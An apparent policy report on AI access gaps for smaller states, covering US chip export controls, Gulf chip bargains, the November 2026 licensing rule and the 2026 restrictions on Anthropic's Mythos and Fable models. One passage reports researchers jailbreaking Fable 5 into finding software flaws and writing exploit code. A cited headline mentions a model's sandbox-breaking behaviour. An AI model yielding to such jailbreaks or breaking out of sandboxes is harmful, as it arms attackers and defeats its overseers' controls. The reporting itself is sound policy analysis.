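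Harithas and Gibson Dunn had both expected the new administration to keep much of the rule, and Harithas had thought it more likely than not that Trump would expand it. His forecast of how other states would respond was never properly tested, because they had four months to react to a cap that was not yet in force. In the best-documented response, the European Commission lobbied Washington. That fits his prediction that states would first try to join the allied group, but it doesn't show whether they would have turned to China or to each other after three years under the cap.

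The planned data centres are better evidence, and they suggest the cap would have restricted a few countries with large commercial projects, above all Malaysia and India. How much compute these countries would have lost depends on how many companies Washington would have approved, and BIS never had to make those decisions.

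## Country licences and bargains for chips

After dropping the 2025 caps, the Trump administration dealt with countries one at a time. It agreed to large chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and in November 2026 it began requiring licences for five countries where it saw a high risk of chips being diverted to China. Until then it relied on older rules that many companies found unclear. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences for advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted in The Independent (Uganda)'s *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms*, thought Chinese companies had very likely been buying these chips in large numbers.

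### What the Gulf states obtained

According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), the UAE's May 2025 agreement with Washington is for up to 500,000 chips a year and begins with a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a five-gigawatt campus. The Emirati AI company G42 is building the data centre, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it.

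Approvals for Gulf companies began on a small scale. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to two companies, one in the UAE and one in Saudi Arabia, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). If these are GB300s, they amount to about 132,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of the world's total in January 2026. The first gigawatt of capacity in Abu Dhabi could power roughly ten times as many. An approval sets only a maximum, and most licensing records are secret, so it is hard to tell how many chips have arrived.

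In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into a group made up mostly of close American allies and listed the Emirati recipients that can import advanced chips without a licence. The list covers government agencies (including the armed forces), local subsidiaries of some large American cloud companies, and two Emirati AI companies. Other Emirati buyers still need a licence, although officials presume approval. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* corrects press reports that the rule had removed licensing altogether. Saudi Arabia has no list of exempt recipients, and its buyers need licences, also under a presumption of approval. Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati arrangement to become the template for other Gulf states.

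### What they gave in return

According to Fudan University, the UAE accepted American security conditions, agreed to remove Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. That averages about $140 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of the country's annual economic output. Emirati investors would own what they bought and expect a return, so the money is not a fee, and governments do not always carry out pledges of this size. But very few smaller states could make such an offer.

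Under the July rule, the two Emirati AI companies on the list also lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless they "become US companies" or BIS decides otherwise. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define the phrase. It could mean moving their headquarters or selling control to Americans. In either case, the chips could stay in Abu Dhabi while the UAE lost some of its authority over the companies using them. The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors and grantees.

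### Whether money can close the gap

If the UAE received all 500,000 chips in a year and they were GB300s, it would gain about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, an eighth of the world's total at the start of 2026. No other smaller state has arranged anything comparable. A rich small state with such an agreement can therefore get much closer to the leaders in compute located on its territory, and far ahead of neighbours without one.

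American companies would control most of that compute. A draft of the 2025 agreement gave a fifth of the chips to G42 and the rest to American companies. G42's share would still be 100,000 chips a year, the size of a frontier cluster in 2026, so the company could in principle own enough hardware to train a frontier model. Training one also takes research experience, and no Gulf developer has released a frontier model yet.

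Woodward and Rogoyski argue that most states can control their data and how and where they run models, but cannot train frontier models as fast as the leaders. The UAE is in almost the opposite position, because it may get enough chips for frontier training, but foreign companies will run much of the compute there and decide what they offer to whom. A state with a few hundred chips of its own and an open-weight model has less capability but more control over it.

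If relations with Washington broke down, the chips that Emirati companies and ministries own would keep running, but American operators could immediately stop serving Emirati customers. Deliveries of new chips would also end, so Emirati-owned clusters would soon fall behind the largest sites. The UAE would have some leverage that a state simply buying chips lacks, because American companies would have billions of dollars of equipment on Emirati land and Washington wants Emirati investment.

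### Packages and partnerships

BIS considered offering similar bargains worldwide. A draft rule that leaked in March 2026 would have conditionally exempted orders of fewer than 1,000 GB300s from full licensing. A company seeking more than 200,000 would have needed security assurances from its government and investment in American AI. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official quoted by Fudan University, worried that Washington wanted to use the licences as leverage over allies rather than for security. The Trump administration withdrew the draft within days.

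The American AI Exports Program began taking proposals a few weeks later. Under the programme, groups of American-led companies offer foreign buyers a package of chips, data storage, models, security and applications. Some groups must supply every part of the package and keep a standing offer, while others form for a single deal and supply only the parts required for it. The Commerce Secretary chooses the groups after consulting other departments, and the exports still have to comply with the chip controls.

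A package like this could help a country that has money but few engineers, since it would not have to assemble the parts itself. It would also make the country dependent on American suppliers for several layers of technology at once, so replacing the chips might mean replacing the models and applications too. It is too early in the programme to know how many smaller states will accept those terms, or whether any poor ones can afford them.

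In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a looser partnership on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips. Singapore and Israel signed its declaration at the launch, and the UAE joined in January 2026. The declaration is not a treaty and gives its members no right to buy chips. The November 2026 rule still imposed licence requirements on Singapore and created new obstacles for Israeli chip designers. The UAE got better terms through its own agreement with Washington.

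### Licences for five countries

BIS released the November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It formally abolished the 2025 framework, including the control on model weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the two main controls that replaced the framework: licences for particular destinations, and a worldwide limit on the computing power that data centres may provide to companies from China and other listed countries.

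Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Officials decide applications case by case, considering American security and foreign policy, how well the destination country controls its own exports, and how far it cooperates with BIS (National Law Review, 2026). A Thai company's chances of getting these chips therefore depend partly on what the Thai government does. BIS can add more countries.

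Buyers are exempt if their headquarters or ultimate parent is American, but the exporter must still report each month what it shipped, to whom, and how powerful the chips were.

The table shows how the rules treat different buyers of the most advanced chips, assuming the buyers will not use the chips to serve companies from listed countries.

| Buyer | Licence needed | How officials decide |
|---|---|---|
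| German company in Germany | No | Not applicable |
| American cloud company in Malaysia | No, but the exporter reports monthly | Not applicable |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes | Case by case |
| Emirati government agency | No | Not applicable |
| Emirati company not on the approved list | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Saudi company in Saudi Arabia | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Cambodian university | Yes | Presumption of denial |

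A Singaporean company now faces a less favourable policy than a Saudi one, although Singapore has long cooperated with American export officials. Washington cites the risk that chips will be diverted to China. In Brazil's case, it pointed to the fast growth of the data centre industry and the presence of Huawei's cloud business, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026), but did not accuse the country of deliberately sending chips to China. Ties to Huawei thus counted against Brazil, and the UAE had to remove the company's equipment as one condition of access.

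### The limit on serving companies from listed countries

The second control applies to data centres everywhere, including those in allied countries. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. In H100s, that is:

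12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758

The same limit comes to about 200 GB300s. Suppose a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, has 5,000 H100s and rents 700 to a Chinese company. The rental is under the limit. If the company rents another 400 at a second site, and the two sites share work as a single system, the total is 1,100 and the operator needs a licence.

The limit also covers customers elsewhere who train or supply models for a company from a listed country. Suppliers must find out who the data centre's customers are, and if the data centre refuses to tell them, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a violation. Chips already installed are covered too, because BIS treats a change to a restricted use as a new transfer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already serving such companies above the limit have 90 days, until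 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by shops and social media, are exempt.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that data centres run by American companies are not exempt from this limit. The law firm also doubts that BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the export rules to cloud computing but has not become law. A court challenge could therefore weaken the limit while leaving the five-country licences in place.

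As with the 2025 cap, the host countries would mainly lose income from Chinese customers, and local users might benefit for a time. The rating agency Fitch, cited in The Free Press Journal's *US AI Chip Curbs Cloud Asia-Pacific Data Centre Boom*, says cloud companies may offer the freed capacity to other customers at a discount. But it also expects the change to hurt the cloud companies' profits, and they may then build less.

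### Haiti, Cambodia and other embargoed states

The list of embargoed countries includes many that are not America's technological rivals. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names 24 countries, including Haiti, Cambodia, Somalia, South Sudan, the Central African Republic and Zimbabwe. Washington drew up the list to control arms sales, and most of these states have no prospect of training a frontier model.

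Smaller embargoed states get worse terms than China for some chips. The case-by-case review that began in January 2026 for chips such as the H200 covers only China and Macau. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes a presumption of denial for all other transactions with embargoed states. A Haitian university would therefore probably be refused an H200 that a Chinese company might be allowed to buy.

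The limit on rented computing should rarely affect these countries directly. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, renting 758 H100s for a year would cost about $20 million, more than most organisations in Haiti or South Sudan could spend. Customers there can stay below the limit and need no licence. The greater danger is that a cloud company refuses them anyway, because checking the ownership of a small Cambodian bank, for example, costs more than the bank would pay. There are no figures yet on how often this happens. The presumption of denial probably does little to widen these states' gap with the frontier, but it could stop a hospital or university from buying even a few advanced chips.

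### Israeli chip designers

The rule also affects states that design chips. Most chip designers have no factories and rely on manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan. Factories and packaging companies need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips, whatever their destination, unless BIS has approved the designer by name or the designer counts as "authorised". Only designers based in Taiwan and certain favoured countries can be authorised, and Holland & Knight points out that Israel is not among them. An Israeli designer without individual approval therefore faces immediate disruption, even though an Israeli data centre can still import Nvidia chips without a destination licence.

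TSMC has put several shipments to Chinese and non-Chinese designers on hold while it checks whether they comply, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. It is not yet clear whether the non-Chinese designers include Israeli companies. The checks can affect chips for phones and cars as well as AI, because factories must presume that many chips made with 16-nanometre or newer processes are for data centres until the designer shows otherwise.

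A state like Israel has the skills to reduce its dependence on Nvidia, so the restriction could create a capability gap that its money and engineers would otherwise have prevented. Individual approvals could remove most of that gap. But waiting for approval would be hardest on new companies, which have no record with the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and little money to keep operating in the meantime.

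### Who gains from the American exemption

American cloud companies gain most directly from the five-country rule. Suppose an American and a Malaysian company each order 10,000 chips for data centres in Johor, and the Malaysian company waits six months for its licence. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the Malaysian company could lose about $130 million in revenue while the American company signs up customers. The Brazilian software association ABES, quoted by Exame, objects that companies competing for the same customers now face different procedures, and that the requirement may also affect universities and research centres.

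Easier access to chips can also help companies get data-centre space. Digital Realty, an American company preparing a 50-megawatt data centre in Singapore, said it may favour tenants who can import chips more easily, according to The Business Times' *'Chilling effect'*. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told reporters that US authorities could verify buyers serving American companies, while buyers with customers from other countries might face more extensive checks (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*).

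The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that analysts expect little harm to Malaysian data centre builders, whose clients are mostly American cloud companies. Those companies might also bring more projects to Malaysia if they struggle to build at home. But only about 30% of the 8.4 gigawatts covered by Malaysian electricity supply agreements is linked to companies with American headquarters, so a large share is potentially exposed to the curbs.

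A Malaysian hospital loses no capability if it can rent the same chips in the same city from Amazon instead of a Malaysian company, and the service may even be better. But the country loses some control, because a supplier subject to American law replaces one that would have owned its chips. Local companies would also have less chance to gain experience in running large AI systems. That experience matters more to countries like Malaysia and Brazil that hope to build an AI industry than to those that only want to use the services.

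### Early reactions and stalled projects

Malaysia chose to comply with the US chip curbs, its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The trade ministry, meanwhile, sought talks with Washington. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the government also plans to make data centres disclose how many US-controlled chips they have. After the United States blacklisted the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed and six related entities on 24 November, Malaysia told data centre operators not to serve them.

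Singapore responded similarly. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, spoke to the head of BIS the day after the announcement, and the two governments agreed to work on "trusted access" for users in Singapore (CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*). Brazil's government set up a task force and stressed that the rule was not a ban. Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reports that officials had not ruled out contesting the rule but were not especially worried.

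The rule gives these governments reason to cooperate. Correio Braziliense's *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026) describes possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and tighter controls on other chips. Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil are therefore bargaining too, to regain the access they had until November. They are offering enforcement, while the UAE offered both enforcement and investment.

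Shipments stopped quickly. According to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners not to send servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and a cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply for the licence data centres now needed. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that by 1 December Nvidia had told local partners the halt was temporary.

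Banks became cautious as well. Several loans have run into trouble, according to NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*:

| Borrower | Loan | Chinese customer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, Malaysia | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Some lenders delayed a decision |
| Aolani, Singapore | $480 million | ByteDance | Several banks reassessed the loan |
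| Digital Halo, for a Malaysian site | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank withdrew |
| GMI Cloud, for a Thai site | $300 million | Tencent | At least one fund declined |

These loans total about $7.8 billion. DayOne, a data centre company whose largest customer is ByteDance, also paused its plan to list shares in the United States, according to HK01's *阿里騰訊傳急煞停數十億貸款 美收緊晶片出口 東南亞窗口遭圍堵*.

All of these projects serve Chinese companies, so they are much stronger evidence that the rule is hitting its intended target than that it is reducing the host countries' own AI capabilities. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) reports that lenders increasingly want proof of an American licence before releasing money for chips. Even a local company with no Chinese customers could then lose its financing while it waits for a BIS licence, whereas an American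 competitor does not need a country licence.

Forecasters expect only modest economic damage so far. CIMB Bank expects the restrictions to take at most 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's growth in 2027, even if they disrupt data centres for six months and postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. An analyst at the investment bank Macquarie predicted a slowdown rather than a halt.

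It is too early to say how much compute the five countries will lose. By early December 2026, the rule had been in force for just over two weeks, and none of the loans above had been confirmed as cancelled. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the rule. The best early measure of the loss will be how quickly BIS decides applications from local companies without Chinese customers, because those companies would otherwise have bought chips for their own countries' use.

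## The 2026 limits on foreign use of the most capable models

In 2026, limits on foreign access spread from chips to hosted models. Anthropic and the US government both restricted who could use Claude Mythos, a series of models unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. At first, Anthropic chose the users. In June the government barred all foreign nationals from the newest version, and for two weeks Anthropic offered it to nobody. American organisations were the first to regain access.

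### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to release to the public. The company gave about 50 organisations access under Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers obtained a similar model. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft among the founding partners. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that US government agencies and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had access.

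Just Security reports that the Trump administration resisted an early plan to add 70 organisations. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new ones in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. That standard favours large countries and multinational suppliers, since an electricity company serving a country of 5 million people could hardly meet it.

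Anthropic did not name the new members. The Financial Times, citing a person familiar with the matter, named 15 countries besides the United States, and Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats the list.

| Region | Countries named |
|---|---|
| Western and northern Europe | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom |
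| East and South Asia | India, Japan, South Korea |
| Oceania | Australia, New Zealand |
| North America | Canada |
| Africa, Latin America, the Middle East, Southeast Asia, eastern Europe | None |

The list may be missing a country or two, since Anthropic gave no exact number. India is the only country on it that is not rich. Singapore and Israel are absent despite their strong technology industries, and so is the United Arab Emirates, which was getting better terms for chips than almost any other smaller state. Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI* also names NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as participants. Poland and other countries without a named participant might have got some help through those two bodies.

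OpenAI made similar choices shortly after Mythos Preview appeared. It released GPT-5.5-Cyber to a limited group, gave the European Commission access and offered "trusted access" to security teams it had verified.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had safeguards to block many requests about cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered it to organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

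Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for every foreign national, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign-national employees.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in a letter. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Anthropic would need a licence to export or re-export the models or to transfer them within the United States, and would face penalties for not complying. The letter resembles the "is-informed" letters the Commerce Department has sent to chip exporters.

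A chip exporter, however, ships an identifiable object to an identifiable buyer. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) asks what is exported when someone uses a hosted model: the weights, the computation that produces an answer, or the capability itself. The department had not published the letter when he wrote, so outsiders could not see how officials had handled this question.

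Anthropic could not apply the order to foreign users alone. A customer's internet address and payment details suggest where they are but don't reveal their nationality. An Indian engineer working for an American company in Texas counted as foreign, and a single company account might cover thousands of employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

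If the order had applied only to users abroad, Anthropic could have kept serving most people in the United States. Under a future order based on nationality, companies that can check users' nationality could cut off foreigners and keep serving Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need such checks.

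Some users kept access during the June shutdown. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that the American companies Dragos and Cisco could still use the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA lost its access.

### Who got the models back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. A source told Reuters that the list included more than 100 US companies and institutions, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Fable 5 remained blocked, even for Americans. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

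Accounts differ on who could use Mythos 5 after that. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the restrictions on both models as removed and presumes the EU would regain access. Anthropic's statement of 30 June also says the controls on both models have ended, but it mentions only "a set of US organizations" as users of Mythos 5 and says talks with the government about other domestic and international partners continue. A note added the next day says access to both models is restored but doesn't specify for whom. A later summary in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* again mentions only US organisations. The order on Mythos 5 therefore ended on 30 June, but foreign partners probably still had to wait for an arrangement with Washington.

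They may have waited a long time. In late August Anthropic was still working with the US government on expanding Glasswing. When it released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it again limited the model to a set of US organisations. Foreigners could use Fable 5.1, the general version released with it.

Foreign companies gained indirect access to Claude Mythos 5 in August. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that customers on its enterprise plan could have the model scan their own code through a product called Claude Security, and it set no nationality condition. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot give the model other instructions. The product covers much of what a bank or hospital needs, but not work such as simulating an attack on its own network.

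By December 2026 the general version was Fable 5.2, released in November and available worldwide through Anthropic and the large cloud companies. Organisations can apply for direct use of Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes for security teams and life scientists. Anthropic no longer describes Mythos as limited to US organisations, but it hasn't said how many foreign applicants it has accepted or whether the US government has a say in each case. US agencies have a clearer path. On 30 November Anthropic announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) that verified American public-sector teams could use Mythos 5.2 in a version of Amazon's cloud built for government work.

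### OpenAI and the British testers

The government also restricted access without issuing orders. On 26 June OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. It first gave the models to a small group of vetted partners and shared the partners' details with the authorities. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but it had reason to think that a refusal might bring an order. An official told Axios that the administration had sent Anthropic its letter after failing to persuade the company to pause its release.

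In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior official, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, said Washington wanted to make American systems secure before sharing them with partners. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that within a month, Anthropic twice declined to submit a model.

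The institute kept some access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that British officials played down the White House request, although it came the same week the prime minister was promoting the institute at the United Nations as a leader in AI safety.

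Washington withdrew the request within about three weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that American developers could again give the institute early access. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) confirms that the institute tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its November release. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change and said a summit with King Charles III helped bring it about. NDTV Profit reports that when Bloomberg asked him whether the change would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

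Britain had unusual advantages in this dispute because its institute is the best-funded government body of its kind and developers value its tests. A state without such a body has less to offer developers and fewer ways to press the US government.

### Government limits and company limits

The table separates the decisions that companies made for themselves from those that Washington ordered or requested.

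| Date in 2026 | Limit | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview only for about 50 organisations | Anthropic |
| 12 June | No foreign nationals on Mythos 5 or Fable 5 | Commerce Department, by order |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 only for selected US organisations | Commerce Department |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 only for vetted partners | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 only for certain US organisations | Anthropic, with the government's part unclear |
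| September | No new models for the UK institute before US tests | White House, by request |
| November | Mythos 5.2 only for vetted organisations | Anthropic |

Anthropic's own limits on Mythos Preview also excluded most Americans. A small software company in Ohio had no more right to use the model than one in Ghana. The limits still favoured the United States in practice, because most of the first 50 partners were American.

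It is unclear how independent Anthropic's choices were. The administration had opposed the smaller expansion in the spring, and Anthropic says it worked closely with the government before announcing the larger one. Some countries may therefore be missing from Glasswing because of government pressure, but there is no public evidence about any particular country.

### The security case

Supporters of limited access argue mainly that it gives defenders time. Just Security notes that hackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6% of discovered software flaws, since turning a flaw into a working attack takes time and expertise. Mythos can do that work on its own, perhaps within minutes or hours. If attackers had it on the same day as everyone else, they could strike before software companies issued fixes and users installed them, which often takes weeks or months.

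This argument supports limiting early access to a small group of users, but it doesn't by itself explain a limit based on nationality. The administration gave a reason more specific to the United States. The official who spoke to Axios in June said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, possibly within weeks. The White House gave much the same reason for its September request. On this reasoning, the temporary gap between the United States and its allies was intended.

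Officials also feared that hostile states would get the models. Reuters reports concern about military intelligence users in China and Russia. Other reports, which Hoefer traces to a single source, suggest that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and that officials worried it might copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic says the government never raised this. There is better evidence for a separate incident in which, according to Just Security, at least one group got into Mythos Preview without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors.

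A report by Amazon researchers seems to have prompted the order. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of technology advisers, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. A ban on foreign nationals was a poor match for this danger, because a jailbreak works equally well for American criminals.

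Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists other explanations for the order that circulated at the time. Some people blamed Anthropic's decision to share a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. Others saw the order as part of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic over military use of its models. If the South Korean explanation is right, Anthropic's decision to give access to a company in one smaller state helped cause the order that cut off all smaller states.

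### Objections

Anthropic complied but disputed the facts. It tested the Amazon findings on other models and reported that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had a commercial interest in reaching this conclusion, but researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong before and after a repair.

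Hoefer shows that the dispute depends on what a government is trying to control. If officials ask how much a model adds to what an adversary can already do, Anthropic's tests are a strong objection, because blocking one of many similar tools denies an adversary little. If they restrict any model with a dangerous ability, it does not matter that other models have it too. Hoefer takes this broader approach seriously because a government cannot take back a capability that has already spread. But the approach could also justify limits on nearly every frontier model, and smaller states would then face them much more often.

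Chatham House objects that the government was inconsistent. In an executive order on 2 June, the government asked developers to submit models for voluntary testing and expressly avoided a licensing system, but ten days later Anthropic needed a licence. Chatham House also argues that cutting off foreign safety institutes would leave countries with weaker shared evidence in a crisis, such as a worldwide financial crash caused by AI.

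The European Commission said the U.S. order underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped the U.S. government would not use this kind of leverage. Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so Gomez stood to benefit from that message.

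Froman thinks other countries now have to choose between American models they could lose at any time and domestic or open-weight models that are less capable. He expects some to accept the weaker models for independence. That would fit Farrell and Newman's prediction that using a hub for coercion drives others away from it. But the British and European governments spent the following months trying to regain or keep access to American models, much as Malaysia and Singapore did with chips in November.

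### Proposals for trusted partners

G7 governments discussed a more lasting arrangement, and Chatham House reports attempts to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most advanced AI. The name echoes Lutnick's letter, but the partners would be countries instead of American companies. There is no public sign that the governments have agreed on a text.

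If the scheme covered only the G7, no new countries would gain access, because all six members besides the United States are already on the Financial Times list of Glasswing countries. Those six would gain some protection against another sudden order, but countries such as Kenya and Peru would still lack access. Chatham House expects the talks to increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between countries with and without access.

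Chatham House's June article describes two options for states other than the United States and China. They can align with one of the two, offering energy, public data or favourable treatment in return for access. This may bring benefits, but it doesn't guarantee access to the best model in a crisis, as ENISA soon found. Or they can act together, building on an existing network of AI institutes that includes the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya. Such a group could share warnings, send help during attacks and negotiate with developers as a bloc. It could not produce a substitute for Mythos, and its members would still need developers to cooperate.

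### How much the limits added to the gap

The June order affected organisations very differently, as the table shows for three hypothetical companies. The American company was among those approved on 26 June, and the Japanese company already had Mythos Preview.

| Company | 9–12 June | 12–26 June | 26–30 June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, in Glasswing | Both models | Neither | Mythos 5 | Both models |
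| Japanese, in Glasswing | Both models | Neither | Neither | Fable 5, with Mythos 5 awaiting an arrangement |
| Kenyan, outside Glasswing | Fable 5 | Neither | Neither | Fable 5 |

Without the order, each company would have kept the access it had on 9 June. During the general shutdown, the American and Japanese companies lost the same two models, so the order added no gap between them until 26 June, when only the American company regained access to Mythos 5. That gap could have lasted until November if the Japanese company had to wait for the new application process.

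The Kenyan company lost Fable 5 for 19 days and then regained it. It lacked Mythos 5 throughout because of Anthropic's selection, not the order. The order therefore caused a lasting additional gap mostly for rich allied countries, which had already been given access to Mythos 5. This estimate assumes that Anthropic would not otherwise have admitted Kenyan organisations to Glasswing during the summer. Anthropic had said in June that it planned to extend Glasswing to many more places, so the order may have prevented some poorer countries from being invited.

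The shutdown could also have left both foreign companies less able to defend themselves, while attackers using open-weight models or stolen accounts for older models kept their access on 12 June. Both companies were without either model for 19 days, which left little time for much harm to occur, though the Japanese company may have lacked Mythos 5 for much longer. There are no reports of an attack that succeeded because of the shutdown.

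Some of the benefits of Mythos also reached countries that could not use it. By June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, many in software used worldwide. When Microsoft fixes Windows, a ministry in Nairobi can install the update. But no American company is likely to examine Kenya's tax system or a local bank's payment software. NDTV Profit reports that two British government pilots using frontier AI found more than 1,000 potential flaws. A government without access would have to look for such flaws in its own systems with weaker tools.

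Permission matters more for models than for chips, because using a model costs so little. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 for every million tokens, or short pieces of text, it reads and $40 for every million it writes. Suppose a government has 10 million lines of code, each about 10 tokens long. Using the model to read all the code 50 times and write 500 million tokens of analysis would cost about $60,000, the price of two advanced chips. Many governments that could never afford a training cluster could pay that, and they would need no extra electricity.

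Smaller states with access to Mythos would still need people to act on its results. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. A ministry with three programmers could receive a thousand warnings and fix only a few dozen that year. Even unlimited access to Mythos would close less of the gap for that ministry than for Japan or Germany.

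## How far open-weight models make up for lost access

A state that loses access to a hosted frontier model can download an open-weight model and run it on its own chips. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best publicly available hosted ones on general tests, and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. That delay hardly matters for some tasks, but it matters most when an opponent has a better model.

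### How analysts measure the lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index that scores models from different years on one scale. He takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high:

lag = date of comparison − date a closed model first reached that score

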